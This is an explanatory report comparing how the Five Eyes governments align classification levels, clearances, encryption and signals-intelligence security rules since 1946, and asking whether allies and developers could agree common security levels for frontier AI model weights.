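# Common security standards among the Five Eyes states and common security levels for AI model weights

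## The five governments, their shared security standards and AI model weights

The Five Eyes is the intelligence and security partnership of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. It grew out of the codebreaking alliances of the Second World War. A British-American agreement of March 5, 1946 continued that cooperation in peacetime, and its later appendices dealt with the other three countries. Some of these appendices appear in the *UKUSA Agreement Release*, a set of declassified papers from the US National Security Agency (NSA).

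Before one government shares intelligence with another, it needs reason to believe that the other will protect the information about as well as it would itself. The five governments have provided this assurance by aligning their classification levels, the cryptography that protects information in transit, the limits on signals that leak from equipment, and the approval of computer systems that hold the information. The weights of frontier AI models (the most capable models at a given time) now pose a similar problem, but companies rather than governments hold most of these weights.

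In all five countries, the signals-intelligence agency or a cybersecurity center inside it sets the technical rules. Each agency tries to read other governments' messages and also advises its own government on protecting its messages. The heads of the five centers signed a joint warning in June 2026, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Five Eyes cyber security agencies statement on the AI shift*, and the table is based on their signatures.

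| Country | Agency | Cybersecurity arm | Part in setting standards |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | National Security Agency (NSA) | Cybersecurity Directorate | Approves cryptography for classified systems |
| United Kingdom | Government Communications Headquarters (GCHQ) | National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) | Approves cryptography; national authority for system security and leaking signals |
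| Canada | Communications Security Establishment Canada (CSE) | Canadian Centre for Cyber Security | National authority for communications security |
| Australia | Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) | Australian Cyber Security Centre | Publishes the Information Security Manual |
| New Zealand | Government Communications Security Bureau (GCSB) | National Cyber Security Centre | Publishes the New Zealand Information Security Manual |

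The table simplifies these arrangements, most of all for the United States. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a civilian body, writes the general catalogue of security controls and the standard for cryptographic modules, while an interagency Committee on National Security Systems adapts such material for classified use. Elsewhere, too, the technical agency works under policy set by another body. Australian government bodies follow the Protective Security Policy Framework. The Australian Government published the current version, *PSPF Annual Release* (2026), on July 1, 2026. The Department of Home Affairs' advice under that framework on the threat from frontier AI referred agencies to the ASD's existing guidance, according to iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI*.

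### A SECRET report from Canberra to London

An official in the Australian Department of Defence who wants to send a report marked SECRET to the Ministry of Defence in London first needs authority to release it to a foreign government. The department's *Interim Public Defence Security Principles Framework* (2026) has a separate control for this step, with an annex on releases under a security agreement. The UK government's *Australia-UK security arrangement*, updated in April 2024, covers the handling and transmission of defense classified information between the two countries.

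It appears to be less formal than a treaty. The UK government's *International Classified Exchanges* (2020), a guide for security officials, listed eight countries with which Britain had a General Security Agreement, a binding treaty on all classified information that passes between two governments. None of Britain's Five Eyes partners was on the list. Defense arrangements contain similar provisions but cover only defense material, and they are often memoranda of understanding.

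Once permission is settled, five things have to match, one of which is the label. The Australian Department of Defence's *Assessing Protecting Official Information Guide* (2025) uses SECRET for information whose release would cause serious damage, such as the disruption of all Defence functions or loss of life. SECRET ranks above PROTECTED and below TOP SECRET. Britain has three tiers, OFFICIAL, SECRET and TOP SECRET, and the UK government's *Government Security Classifications Policy* (2024) sets controls for each in proportion to the harm a leak would cause and the attackers likely to be interested. British staff protect foreign material at the corresponding British tier, so they handle the report as UK SECRET, with a few additional requirements. They leave the Australian marking on it.

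Each reader in London also needs a security clearance, a government's finding that a person may see information up to a given classification level. The UK government requires a vetting level called Security Check for foreign SECRET information and the more thorough Developed Vetting for foreign TOP SECRET. The reader must also need the report for their work, and a reader from a third country will usually need Australia's written approval. If the reader works for a contractor that will keep the report on its premises, the site needs a facility security clearance, the equivalent finding about a place.

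Britain requires its own SECRET material to be encrypted with a suitably approved cryptographic product before it crosses an unaccredited network. Even for foreign RESTRICTED material, two levels below SECRET, the NCSC or the partner government must have approved the product, which rules out a good commercial product that neither has examined. The two ends also need compatible devices and matching keys, so the governments have to agree on a product before they need to send anything urgent.

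Encryption does not protect a report while it is open on a screen. Screens, cables and processors give off electromagnetic signals, and someone close enough may be able to reconstruct the data from them. Limiting these signals is called emanations security, or TEMPEST. British rules require TEMPEST measures for foreign SECRET and TOP SECRET information, but not for RESTRICTED.

The computer that stores the report in London must be accredited, meaning that a responsible authority has formally decided that the system may handle information of a given sensitivity and has accepted the remaining risks. Even a cleared reader with an approved encryption device may not forward the report to an ordinary office network. Paper copies are sent in two tamper-evident envelopes, recorded in a register and signed for on delivery. When a copy is no longer needed, one cleared person destroys it in front of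 another.

### Three ways of harmonizing

Governments can align requirements like these by adopting *identical rules*, so that every party applies the same text, tests and numerical limits. They can agree on a *common minimum standard*, which every party must meet and may exceed. Or they can use *mutual recognition*, accepting another party's approval without repeating the assessment.

The Canberra report depends on more than one of these. The UK government describes its General Security Agreements as setting "common minimum standards", under which each side promises the other's secrets a "similar or acceptable" level of protection, not necessarily the same one. Each government recognises the other's personnel clearances, and a person's home country usually does the vetting. For contractors' sites, one government confirms the clearance to the other, and a contractor's own assurance does not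 count. Nearly identical rules are found in cases such as the joint British-American security regulations attached to the 1946 agreement.

Identical rules leave little to interpret, but no party can change them alone. A minimum standard leaves room for national law and practice, but causes some friction where one party sets a higher standard than another. A few foreign governments, for example, require site clearances even for RESTRICTED contracts. Britain does not issue clearances at that level and advises contractors who are asked for one to remind the foreign customer of this. Recognizing each other's approvals saves the most labor but requires the most trust, since a careless assessor in one country can expose every party's secrets. It usually needs a minimum standard as well, because a government can't rely much on an approval without knowing what the assessor checked.

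### What model weights are

A neural network turns an input into an output through a very long series of multiplications and additions. The weights are the learned numbers in that calculation. Training adjusts them a little at a time, using a vast amount of data, until the outputs become useful. Nearly everything the trained model can do is stored in the weights. Anyone who has them, the model's code and enough suitable computers can run the model without help from the company that trained it.

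The size is easy to work out. Developers often keep the number of parameters to themselves, so take a round figure of one trillion, each stored as a two-byte number:

1,000,000,000,000 parameters × 2 bytes = 2,000,000,000,000 bytes = 2 terabytes

A portable drive can hold the weights, which take up 16 trillion bits, or two terabytes. Sending them over a connection of one gigabit per second would take about four and a half hours. Storing each parameter in one byte would halve the size and the time but lose some precision. A one-megabyte report would cross the same connection in under a hundredth of a second. A theft over the network would therefore take long enough to give defenders a chance to notice it, but a thief could also carry the weights out of the building in a pocket.

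A developer cannot recall stolen model weights, and may not know they were stolen, because copying leaves the original in place. A developer that offers a model over the internet can refuse a customer, keep logs, filter answers or withdraw the model, but none of these measures works on a copy on someone else's machines. The thief can duplicate the file, pass it on, or train the model further to remove its refusals. The owner of a stolen cryptographic key can issue a new one, after which the old key opens no new messages, but there is no comparable remedy for a model that already runs elsewhere. The damage shrinks over time as better models appear, much as most military secrets lose their value.

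Weights are also harder to lock away than a SECRET report, which can stay in a safe until somebody needs it. While a model is in service, its weights have to be in the memory of many processors, often at several sites, as requests arrive from outside.

### The question for allies and developers

Could allied governments and AI developers agree on levels of protection for weights, as the governments did for secret documents?

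Much of the technical material seems to carry over to model weights. In the NSA's *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), agencies of all five countries called weights "a particularly critical component to protect" and recommended safeguards that an official handling the Canberra report would recognize. They advised requiring two people to act together for access, storing encryption keys in a hardware security module, a device built to resist tampering, and keeping the weights in an isolated zone. They also mentioned protection against emanations. The research organization RAND has proposed a scale of security levels from SL1 to SL5, each set by the strongest attacker it should stop. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a later attempt to specify the top level in detail, cites NIST's control catalogue, the American intelligence community's rules for secure rooms and the NSA's 1992 requirements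 for TEMPEST testing.

The harder part of setting common security levels for AI model weights is getting everyone involved to agree and giving them a reason to. Governments own the documents covered by their security agreements, but weights usually belong to a company, which has shareholders and engineers who are used to moving fast. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, a 2025 paper on possible institutions for governing AI, includes a proposal for a US-led allied partnership to develop advanced AI under very strict security. The paper predicts that such security would slow research and make it harder to hire and keep staff.

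Agreement on security would not necessarily lead anyone to share, either. Britain's conditions for sending its own classified material abroad are a demonstrable business requirement, a recipient with a need to know, the originator's consent, a partner able and willing to protect the material, and agreed protective arrangements. A common security level would help with only the last two. An American official or company could accept that an ally's data center is secure enough and still refuse to share. According to the proposal for an allied partnership, the US government "may simply not want to share any access" to advanced AI.

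### Whether a common level exists

A search of public documents up to December 2026 found no common Five Eyes security level for model weights. One may still exist, because the search was not exhaustive and would not have found a classified agreement. Several joint publications cover closely related subjects, and none of those whose contents are clear includes a common level.

The 2024 guidance from the NSA and its partners comes closest to a common standard for protecting model weights. It lists safeguards for weights but does not group them into levels, so an organization cannot claim to have reached a given level and an ally has no level to recognize. It is written for organizations that run AI systems built by someone else, which leaves out the developers that hold the most valuable weights. The May 2026 guidance on AI agents, recorded in Digital Policy Alert's *Six international cybersecurity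 agencies published guidance on careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026), also covers adopting AI services. The joint warning of June 2026 urges leaders to patch faster, retire old systems and prepare for breaches, but does not cover weights.

When ministers met in Sydney on August 25 and 26, 2026, they committed to work with industry on "enabling timely access to frontier models" and discussed which characteristics of a model might call for more government scrutiny, according to the communiqué, the Australian Department of Home Affairs' *Five Country Ministerial 2026* (2026). Governments could one day use a list of such characteristics to decide which models need which protection, but the communiqué contains no such list and sets no level of protection for weights. Access was also the theme at the G7 summit in June, where leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme for the use of American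 models, as reported in techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026). Australia and New Zealand are not G7 members.

Fewer governments have so far worked on standards themselves. Britain and Canada agreed in October 2026 to collaborate on technical standards for AI as part of the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026). A day earlier, Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, published *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), a plan to work with companies on best practice that "could later inform formal technical standards". The institute added that it was not seeking to mandate requirements.

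In the United States, graded security levels are at the proposal stage. *AI Integrity* (2026) urges NIST to write voluntary standards for frontier developers, with three levels modeled on RAND's scale, to guard against tampering with models as well as theft. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a policy proposal from November, argues that AI has no agreed safeguards to match each level of risk. It would give NIST, the national laboratories and the security agencies six months to publish a hazard scale like those for nuclear facilities and biological laboratories.

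## The common rules for signals intelligence, 1946 to 1961

The American and British codebreaking authorities put most of the detail of their 1946 agreement, now known as UKUSA, in appendices. Appendix B contained the security rules for communications intelligence, or COMINT, which meant both what a government learned by intercepting foreign communications and the technical material behind it. A version of the appendix revised on March 27, 1953, survives almost complete in NSA's *Principles of Security and Dissemination* (1953).

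The agreement in force today is secret, so outsiders cannot tell which of these rules still apply. The declassified papers are mostly rules and committee memoranda and include no inspection reports, so they contain very little evidence of how well the governments followed the rules they had agreed to.

The commitment to share intelligence was in the main agreement, separate from the commitment to protect it. In a 1956 redraft, which survives with LSIB's *Amendment No. 4 to the Appendices to the UKUSA Agreement* (1955), the two sides agreed to exchange the products of their interception, codebreaking and translation without restriction. Either side needed the other's consent to exclude a piece of work, but could withhold a method by giving notice. Appendix B therefore supported an exchange that the governments had already decided on.

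### A minimum for each country's own rules

Each government continued to write its own COMINT regulations, in whatever form suited its ministries and agencies, but they had to agree with the principles of Appendix B and observe its standards "as a minimum". Each side then sent its regulations to the other, so officials could see how their partner had turned the shared principles into instructions to staff. This is a better check than a general assurance of equal protection.

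NSA's *Tabular Comparison of Appendices to U.S.-British COMINT Agreement* sets the 1946 and 1948 versions side by side. Both required only that national regulations agree with the common principles "in every respect". The 1953 text kept that phrase and added the word "minimum".

The 1953 revision also replaced a simpler scheme with two classes of material: Special Intelligence, mostly from broken codes, and Traffic Intelligence, mostly from what an eavesdropper can learn without breaking codes. A memorandum released by the NSA describes the 1948 amendments as relatively unimportant, so the 1953 revision seems to have been the first substantial one.

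### The two texts of March 1953

A nearly identical version of Appendix B, also released as NSA's *Principles of Security and Dissemination* (1953), is dated March 19, eight days before the March 27 version. Its parties are the United States Communications Intelligence Board (USCIB) and the London Signals Intelligence Board (LSIB), the committees that governed signals intelligence in the two countries. In the later version, the second party is a body called CRC.

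CSE's *CANUSA Agreement* (1949), a letter from Ottawa to the American board, gives CRC's full name as the Canadian Communications Research Committee. Canada Declassified's *The Canadian-British SIGINT Communications Conference 1949-50 (London)* describes the committee as overseeing Canada's signals intelligence work. Lux Ex Umbra's *ATIpper #4* (2017), a post on a blog about Canadian signals intelligence, identifies CRC and USCIB as the signatories of CANUSA, the agreement between Canada and the United States.

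The March 27 text is therefore the Canadian-American counterpart of the British-American one. Lux Ex Umbra's *CANUSA Agreement, Appendix B* (2016) reached the same conclusion. It also points out that the American censors deleted one mention of Canada but left others, apparently without realizing that the whole document concerned Canada.

Most of the differences are predictable. For example, the earlier text allows protected mail under the control of the United States or the United Kingdom, and the later one names Canada in place of the United Kingdom. The censors cut different passages from the two copies, so each fills some of the other's gaps.

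In 1953, three governments shared a standard through two bilateral documents with almost the same wording, and the American board was a party to both. According to NSA's *Final Report* (1953), signed at the end of the British-American conference on March 25, LSIB would ratify Appendix B subject to comment from the Canadian, Australian and New Zealand authorities.

### Three categories and a joint list

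Appendix B sorted COMINT by how much protection its source and content needed.

| Category | Typical contents | Classification | Codeword | Readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| III | Most results of codebreaking | TOP SECRET | Yes | Specially admitted people |
| II | Most traffic analysis; results from some weaker codes | SECRET | Yes | Specially admitted people |
| I | Certain low-level material, such as plain-language tactical messages | CONFIDENTIAL or higher | No | Normal recipients of intelligence at that classification |

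Traffic analysis means studying call signs, message headings, direction-finding bearings and the volume of messages. It can show where a unit is and who it reports to even when nobody can read its messages.

The boards placed a source in a category by weighing the value of its content and the difficulty of intercepting and solving it. They considered how sophisticated the target country was in cryptography and how highly that country had classified the message. They then weighed the benefit of wider use against the risk of losing the source. The March 19 copy also lists whether codebreakers in other countries, beyond American and British control, could exploit the same material, a factor missing from the Canadian copy. Anyone proposing a lower category also had to remember that a class of COMINT, once downgraded, could not "effectively be upgraded".

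Two committees could have applied these criteria differently, so the boards kept joint lists of what belonged in each category. Results of codebreaking went into Category III by default. The technical staffs on both sides maintained a list of foreign cipher systems that they agreed were suitable for Category II, and either party could then move a listed system down after weighing the risks. It notified the other party at once, and the other had to make the same move. Because they had negotiated when compiling the list, neither side had to bargain in a hurry. The lists also made it less likely that the same material would be SECRET in one capital and TOP SECRET in the other.

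Putting the scheme into practice took more than a year. In July 1954, an American committee agreed where to place particular systems and classes (USCIB, *Delineation of Categories of COMINT*, 1954). The appendix had still not been fully implemented the following month (USCIB, *Emergency Dissemination of COMINT to Non-indoctrinated Persons*, 1954).

The rules on classifications and codewords allowed little national variation, unlike much of the rest of the appendix. The codeword separated COMINT from everything else at the same classification, so a TOP SECRET clearance did not by itself give access to Category III. The codeword was itself secret, and staff could not use it as a codeword in front of outsiders. CANOE, FROTH and EIDER, which follow TOP SECRET on pages of the released documents, appear to be examples. In 1953 the boards agreed to replace each codeword every two years. Papers filed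 with the LSIB amendment show that by 1956 they had dropped this timetable and changed a codeword whenever either board saw a need.

### Who was admitted

An annexure to the Canadian-American text set a minimum for vetting. Each person had to be of excellent character and discretion and "of unquestioned loyalty", without exception. The other three requirements allowed exceptions, but only in a case of compelling need:

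- The person and the members of his immediate family should be citizens of the United States, Canada or the United Kingdom.
- No member of his immediate family, and nobody else to whom affection, kinship or obligation tied him, should be of dubious loyalty.
- None of these people should live in, or be a citizen of, a country whose basic or critical interests were opposed to those of the United States and Canada.

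The investigation had to cover enough of the person's life to leave no reasonable doubt. People who passed it swore an oath of secrecy, and another when they no longer needed access. Investigators made further checks on those who stayed for a long time, as far as capacity allowed. The annexure did not fix how many years an investigation should cover or what counted as dubious loyalty, so two agencies could have met the same minimum with investigations of quite different depth.

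This vetting minimum is on record only between the United States and Canada. The NSA's final report of the British-American conference lists two annexures to Appendix B, and neither is about vetting. The appendix itself required investigation and clearance, and it required each side to tell the other what standards it applied. A British equivalent of the annexure may exist among papers that are still secret.

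Before handling Category II or III material, a cleared person also had to be "indoctrinated", the boards' term for a briefing on what COMINT was and how to protect it. Even then, he saw only the categories he needed for his work. In extraordinary conditions, a senior officer could admit someone before the clearance investigation was complete.

Each party kept a complete list of the people it had admitted and told the other approximately how many there were in each department, by category. The two boards had exchanged such figures since 1946. The figures did not include names, but a partner would have seen from them if a secret was spreading through a ministry.

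A Canadian who wanted access to American Category II or III material needed the approval of his own agency or board, which also decided how much access he should have. This was close to mutual recognition of clearances, which later bilateral agreements made more general, but the rule did not oblige the Americans to grant him access.

The boards also wanted to keep people with current knowledge of COMINT off duties where they might be captured and interrogated, such as raids or flights over enemy territory. Someone who knew about Category II material had to wait six months after leaving it before taking on such a duty, and someone who knew about Category III had to wait at least a year. Those with precise knowledge of the most sensitive techniques could not take on these duties unless their board approved an exception.

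The appendix prohibited giving Category II or III material to anyone through whom it might reach a person or group able to use it for commercial gain. The allies could therefore build their standard around government bodies, which is not possible for model weights.

### Transmission and breaches

Category III material could travel unencrypted in only three ways: sealed and carried by a trusted courier over an approved route, over a landline approved for the purpose, or inside a fully protected local system. Each party told the other about approved routes that crossed a third country. Encrypted Category III material had to go over cryptographic channels provided expressly for COMINT. In 1946 the boards had required these channels to be at least as secure as the CCM, a wartime cipher machine. Category II material could also go by protected government mail or, if encrypted, over the most secure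 channel available.

Another annexure dealt with listening posts that an enemy might overrun. The responsible authorities graded each location as protected, risky or dangerous. At a risky post, staff could hold only the Category III material that their current task required, and a third of them had to be able to destroy all the classified COMINT there in time. A dangerous post could hold no Category III material, and its smallest shift had to be able to destroy everything.

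Each party also had to report its own failures whenever COMINT or its codewords had been compromised, or could be presumed to have been, and whenever unauthorized people had learned of a codebreaking success. The report had to set out the facts and the party's conclusions. A party could stay silent only if it had good reason to believe that the leak had not reached foreign nationals and would not reach them.

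The government that had lost the material made this judgment itself. It had an interest in deciding that the leak had gone no further, and a partner that received no report could not question the decision. A second rule partly made up for this weakness. When either party noticed that a foreign country had significantly changed its codes or communications security, it had to tell the other, and both had to examine the possible causes and exchange their findings. This might reveal an unreported leak, though probably after the source was gone.

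### One intercepted message

Suppose a Canadian station in 1953 picks up a plain-language radio message ordering an artillery battery to fire on a numbered square of a local map grid at six in the morning.

Until someone analyzes it, the message is raw traffic, which is at least CONFIDENTIAL but has no codeword or category. The party that does the analysis, in this case Canada, assigns the category. Nobody has broken a cipher, so the result counts as traffic intelligence. Plain-text tactical messages belong in Category I, even when they use a local grid for directing artillery, as long as the report contains no enciphered map references, no interpretation of complex changing call signs and no results of advanced traffic analysis. This report contains none of these, so it falls in Category I, is CONFIDENTIAL and needs no codeword.

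The report can now go to a field officer who has never had a COMINT briefing. The sender should use COMINT channels if possible, but may use ordinary channels for CONFIDENTIAL intelligence. A radio transmission should normally be in cipher. If no secure link is available and the need is urgent, the sender may use plain language, preferably as an order that does not reveal its origin. "Clear the crossroads by 0530" would be safer than the text of the intercept. The officer should also try to arrange another apparent explanation for the move, such as a reconnaissance flight. If the enemy captures the report and can see where it came from, Canada has to inform the American board.

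If the battery had enciphered the grid reference and a cryptanalyst had solved it, the solution would fall into Category III by default instead of Category I, or into Category II if that cipher was on the joint list and one of the parties had moved it down. A Category III report would be TOP SECRET, carry a codeword and need a special cryptographic channel. Outside narrow exceptions, only briefed recipients could read it, and nobody could act on it without a suitable cover. The exception for an extreme emergency required an imminent threat to vital national interests and a decision at the highest level. One battery's fire would hardly justify that, so the officer at the crossroads might well be told nothing. The boards had created Category I because some intelligence is useful only if many people can see it quickly, and they accepted a greater risk of losing the source in return.

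### How Australia and New Zealand came in

Canada had its own agreement with the United States, but Australia and New Zealand entered the system through Britain. Appendix J of the UKUSA agreement covered the Commonwealth countries, which were neither parties to the agreement nor "Third Parties". USCIB could make arrangements with Australian or New Zealand agencies only through LSIB or with its prior approval. Before making arrangements with Canadian agencies, USCIB only had to ask for LSIB's views.

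Britain made acceptance of the rules a condition of entry. By the mid-1950s LSIB had obtained formal assurances from Canada, Australia and New Zealand that they would follow the UKUSA terms on third parties, security and commercial use. They also had to give "an unequivocal acceptance" of IRSIG, a set of regulations for handling signals intelligence, and Britain would continue to cooperate only if they kept to it. New members therefore had to accept the existing rules in full, whatever chance they had to comment on later revisions.

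Annexure J1 set out the practical arrangements. The American board's executive committee approved a draft in May 1955, according to USCIB's *Revision of Appendix "J" to the UKUSA Agreement* (1955), and the NSA lists a later version from February 13, 1961. In the mid-1950s version, the signals intelligence center in Melbourne was a joint British, Australian and New Zealand organization with an integrated staff. It belonged to the Australian Department of Defence, while GCHQ controlled technical matters on LSIB's behalf. The center and the NSA exchanged material directly on tasks that the NSA judged to be within their field of collaboration, though either could withhold material in special circumstances. British staff at the center could see how it handled COMINT, so Britain did not have to rely on written assurances alone.

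Australia did not sign a corresponding agreement with the United States. Station HYPO's *Six Decades of Second Party Relations* (2025) records that a modified form of the British-American agreement served as the model, with an American liaison officer in Melbourne from 1954 and an Australian one at the NSA from 1955. New Zealand played a smaller part. Filer's *Signals Intelligence in New Zealand during the Cold War* (2019) describes how the country's intercept station at Waiouru kept a limited watch under Melbourne's direction. New Zealand set up its own signals intelligence agency, the GCSB, only in 1977, and the US Director of Central Intelligence approved a direct arrangement with it in March 1980.

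## Matching classification levels and clearances

The signals-intelligence boards of the 1950s sorted their material using joint lists. Most of what the five governments send one another, such as ship designs and diplomatic reports, falls outside those lists. Each government labels this material under its own rules, and the recipient has to work out how to protect material with that label. The requirements are spread across separate agreements, most of them between two governments.

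### The agreements of 1961 and 2002

The United States and Britain concluded their General Security Agreement on April 14, 1961, in letters between the British ambassador, Harold Caccia, and the US secretary of state, Dean Rusk. Part of it continued an older practice. According to policy papers from the late 1940s, published by the US State Department, Britain was expected to seek American consent before sharing information of American or joint origin with third nations.

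The agreement was secret for decades. When a member of parliament asked for a copy in 2000, a defense minister replied that it was still classified and that both governments would have to agree to release it (Hansard, *HC Deb 08 March 2000 vol 345 c708W*, 2000). The State Department disclosed the text only after a lawsuit in 2017. Privacy International's *Newly Disclosed Documents on the Five Eyes Alliance* (2018) quotes the main provisions.

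The central provision requires the receiving government to give the information a classification of its own, with protection "equivalent to or greater than" what the sender requires. A British official with an American SECRET paper must therefore check how Americans have to protect it and choose a British level with rules at least as strict. How Britain treats its own papers does not matter for this test. The letters are slightly looser, requiring "substantially the same degree of protection", which might allow a weaker safe in a better-guarded building. They also require the recipient to use the information only for the purpose for which it was received and to respect patents, copyrights and trade secrets.

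Under a two-party agreement between the US and the UK, neither government may pass the other's information to a third government without approval. This applies even to Canada, Australia and New Zealand, so the UK can't forward an American paper to Australia without US consent. The sender can consent in advance through the marking. For example, an Australian paper marked SECRET REL AUS/CAN/UK/NZL/USA can be released to all five governments.

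Australia's agreement with the United States, which uses a different test, replaced three arrangements that were not legally binding: two from August 29, 1950, on security and on the disclosure of military information, and a general agreement of May 2, 1962. The United States asked for a binding treaty in February 2000, although neither side had accused the other of breaking its commitments. A committee of the Australian Parliament reviewed the treaty in 2002 and recommended ratification. The two governments signed it on June 25 that year, and it took effect on November 7 through an exchange of notes, according to a US government list of treaties.

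Article 4 requires each country to protect the other's information at least as strictly as its own information at the corresponding classification level. An Australian agency complies if it treats an American SECRET document like an Australian SECRET document, even if American agencies guard theirs more closely. Officials can follow this rule without learning a foreign system. The rule gives the sender adequate protection only if the two levels really correspond and the countries' standards are close. This is presumably why Article 13 requires each country to explain its standards on request and to report changes in its laws that affect them.

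The treaty provides little means of enforcement. The two governments settle disputes by consultation, and no court or tribunal may hear them. Australian officials told the committee that there was no formal monitoring, only regular contact between the two security authorities and occasional visits. But the treaty is stricter about leaks than the signals-intelligence rules of 1953, which allowed a government not to disclose some leaks to the other. The recipient must report any loss or suspected compromise immediately, then investigate and share its findings.

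Countries outside the Five Eyes also have agreements of this type. The United States concluded one with the Netherlands on August 18, 1960, eight months before the British one, as Overheid.nl's *Security Implementing Arrangement for Operations* (1990) records. The Australian committee had recently reviewed similar agreements with South Africa and Denmark. The Australian Department of Defence's *Defence Security of Information Agreements / Arrangements (SIAs)* (2024) warns staff that an agreement does not give blanket approval for release. The department's *Defence Security Principles Framework* (2026) has a separate annex for releases outside any agreement, so release is sometimes possible without one.

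Britain's 2020 list of its General Security Agreements leaves out the one with the United States, perhaps because neither government had published it. But in an August 2011 note, the US State Department relied on that agreement as the basis for giving British-cleared staff access to American classified equipment and data.

### The levels side by side

The table ranks the current levels by the harm a leak would cause. A dash means that the official source documents give no level or match.

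| Harm from a leak | United States | United Kingdom | Australia | Canada | New Zealand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exceptionally grave | TOP SECRET | TOP SECRET | TOP SECRET | – | – |
| Serious | SECRET | SECRET | SECRET | – | – |
| Damage to national security, short of serious | CONFIDENTIAL | No level; foreign CONFIDENTIAL generally protected as SECRET | No level since 2018 | – | – |
| Moderate or limited | No classified level | OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE | PROTECTED; OFFICIAL: Sensitive | PROTECTED A and B, with no agreed British match | – |
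| Little or none | Unclassified | OFFICIAL | OFFICIAL | – | – |

The American levels come from the US Intelligence Community's *Principles of Classification Management for the Intelligence Community*, the British ones from the UK government's classification policy, and the Australian ones from the Australian Department of Defence's *Guide to Assessing and Protecting Official Information*.

The gaps for Canada and New Zealand reflect missing evidence and do not mean that either country lacks these levels. Canada's 1953 signals-intelligence rules with the United States used TOP SECRET, SECRET and CONFIDENTIAL. The five-country release marking also shows that all five governments can receive Australian papers at SECRET, but not how Canada or New Zealand then protects them.

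The top two rows are easy to match because all three governments with published definitions reserve SECRET for serious damage and TOP SECRET for exceptionally grave damage. An older US Army rule, *AR 380-5 Chapter XI Foreign Government Information*, states that foreign designations "generally parallel" American ones, except for RESTRICTED.

Even at the top levels, the definitions leave room for judgment. American levels depend only on the expected damage, while the British SECRET and OFFICIAL tiers also depend on the expected attackers: sophisticated and well-resourced ones for SECRET, and a broad range for OFFICIAL. Australia's guide gives financial thresholds for some levels. For example, a leak that could cost Defence between 100 million and 10 billion Australian dollars suggests a PROTECTED classification. A defense official told the parliamentary committee that American and Australian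 levels differed because different bureaucracies had different names for substantially the same information, and that there was "always an element of subjectivity in those judgments".

### What happened when Britain and Australia dropped levels

Britain moved to three tiers in 2014 and dropped CONFIDENTIAL and RESTRICTED. The Australian Department of Defence's *Changes to the Classification System* describes a smaller Australian reform in October 2018, which removed CONFIDENTIAL, replaced UNCLASSIFIED with OFFICIAL, and replaced FOR OFFICIAL USE ONLY with OFFICIAL: Sensitive. The United States kept CONFIDENTIAL, although its intelligence agencies have studied whether they could drop it.

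These reforms were largely meant to simplify domestic work, but partners kept sending papers with labels that no longer had a counterpart, and old agreements still used those labels. Such mismatches had existed on a smaller scale before the reforms. For example, the United States had no RESTRICTED level in 2002, so it agreed to treat Australian RESTRICTED papers as CONFIDENTIAL, one level higher.

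Britain and Australia updated the matches in their 2018 defense security arrangement through letters dated March 19, 2024. Suppliers learned the details from the UK Ministry of Defence's *UK-Australia Arrangements for the Handling and Transmission of Defence Classified Information* (2024), issued on June 14. Between the two governments, Australian PROTECTED and Australian OFFICIAL: Sensitive both correspond to UK OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE. Two levels have therefore become one, and the notice restores part of the difference with separate duties for companies:

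| Material | Who holds it | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Australian PROTECTED | Supplier to the UK Ministry of Defence | As UK OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE, plus British rules for foreign RESTRICTED |
| Australian OFFICIAL: Sensitive | Supplier to the UK Ministry of Defence | As UK OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE |
| UK OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE | Australian supplier | As Australian OFFICIAL: Sensitive |

The match works less well from British to Australian levels than in the other direction. If a British company writes a report as sensitive as an Australian PROTECTED one, Britain marks it OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE, and an Australian company then handles it as OFFICIAL: Sensitive, a level below PROTECTED. A document that originates in Australia avoids this problem because it keeps its Australian marking wherever it is sent.

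British suppliers protect Australian documents marked FOR OFFICIAL USE ONLY as UK OFFICIAL. Australia has since replaced that marking with OFFICIAL: Sensitive, which Britain treats as OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE. An Australian document from 2019 could therefore need approved encryption in Britain, even though a 2017 document with the same content can apparently be sent by ordinary email.

Vetting differs too. An Australian needs a Baseline security clearance to read PROTECTED material, while a British supplier's employee needs only basic recruitment checks. These cover identity, nationality, the right to work and past employment, plus criminal records where national rules require it. The two governments seem to have accepted this difference deliberately, since they wrote the checks into the arrangement.

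Australia's PROTECTED classification has had other foreign equivalents. The text of an agreement between Australia and the European Union, tabled in the Australian Parliament, matches PROTECTED with CONFIDENTIAL and places it above RESTRICTED. The foreign equivalent of an Australian classification therefore depends on which agreement covers the document.

Britain and Canada have no agreed equivalence between UK OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE and Canadian PROTECTED A and B, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Arrangements for the Handling and Transmission of Classified and Protected Information* (2023). Companies exchange information at these levels because both countries are building frigates from the British Type 26 design. An industrial security arrangement of September 7, 2016 gives a general assurance of protection, and the contracts contain the specific rules. Each government attaches handling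 instructions to its own material, and the other's contractors follow them. This can work for the shipbuilders, but the next joint program may have to draft such clauses again, and an engineer who works on two programs may have to learn two sets.

### An American CONFIDENTIAL paper in London

Suppose an American office sends the Ministry of Defence a CONFIDENTIAL assessment of a foreign port. UK government guidance generally prescribes protecting such a paper as SECRET, which avoids the risk of falling below the 1961 test. By the American definition, a leak would damage national security, but not seriously, so the paper might fit OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE on harm alone, since that marking covers moderate damage. However, people without any national security vetting can read OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE papers, which might not meet US requirements.

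As with a foreign SECRET paper, each reader needs a Security Check, and a contractor that keeps a copy needs a cleared site. Staff keep the paper in a container approved for UK SECRET or in a storage area with extra controls. The handling still differs from SECRET, since staff need not enter the paper in a register or follow the foreign SECRET rules on leaking signals.

The guidance warns British staff about "unintended consequences for international partners", such as requiring a partner to hold a SECRET clearance to see its own CONFIDENTIAL material. For example, a British official arranging a meeting about the port might think of the assessment as SECRET and ask the American embassy to confirm that everyone attending has a SECRET clearance. The American who wrote the assessment may have a lower clearance and so be unable to take part in discussing it.

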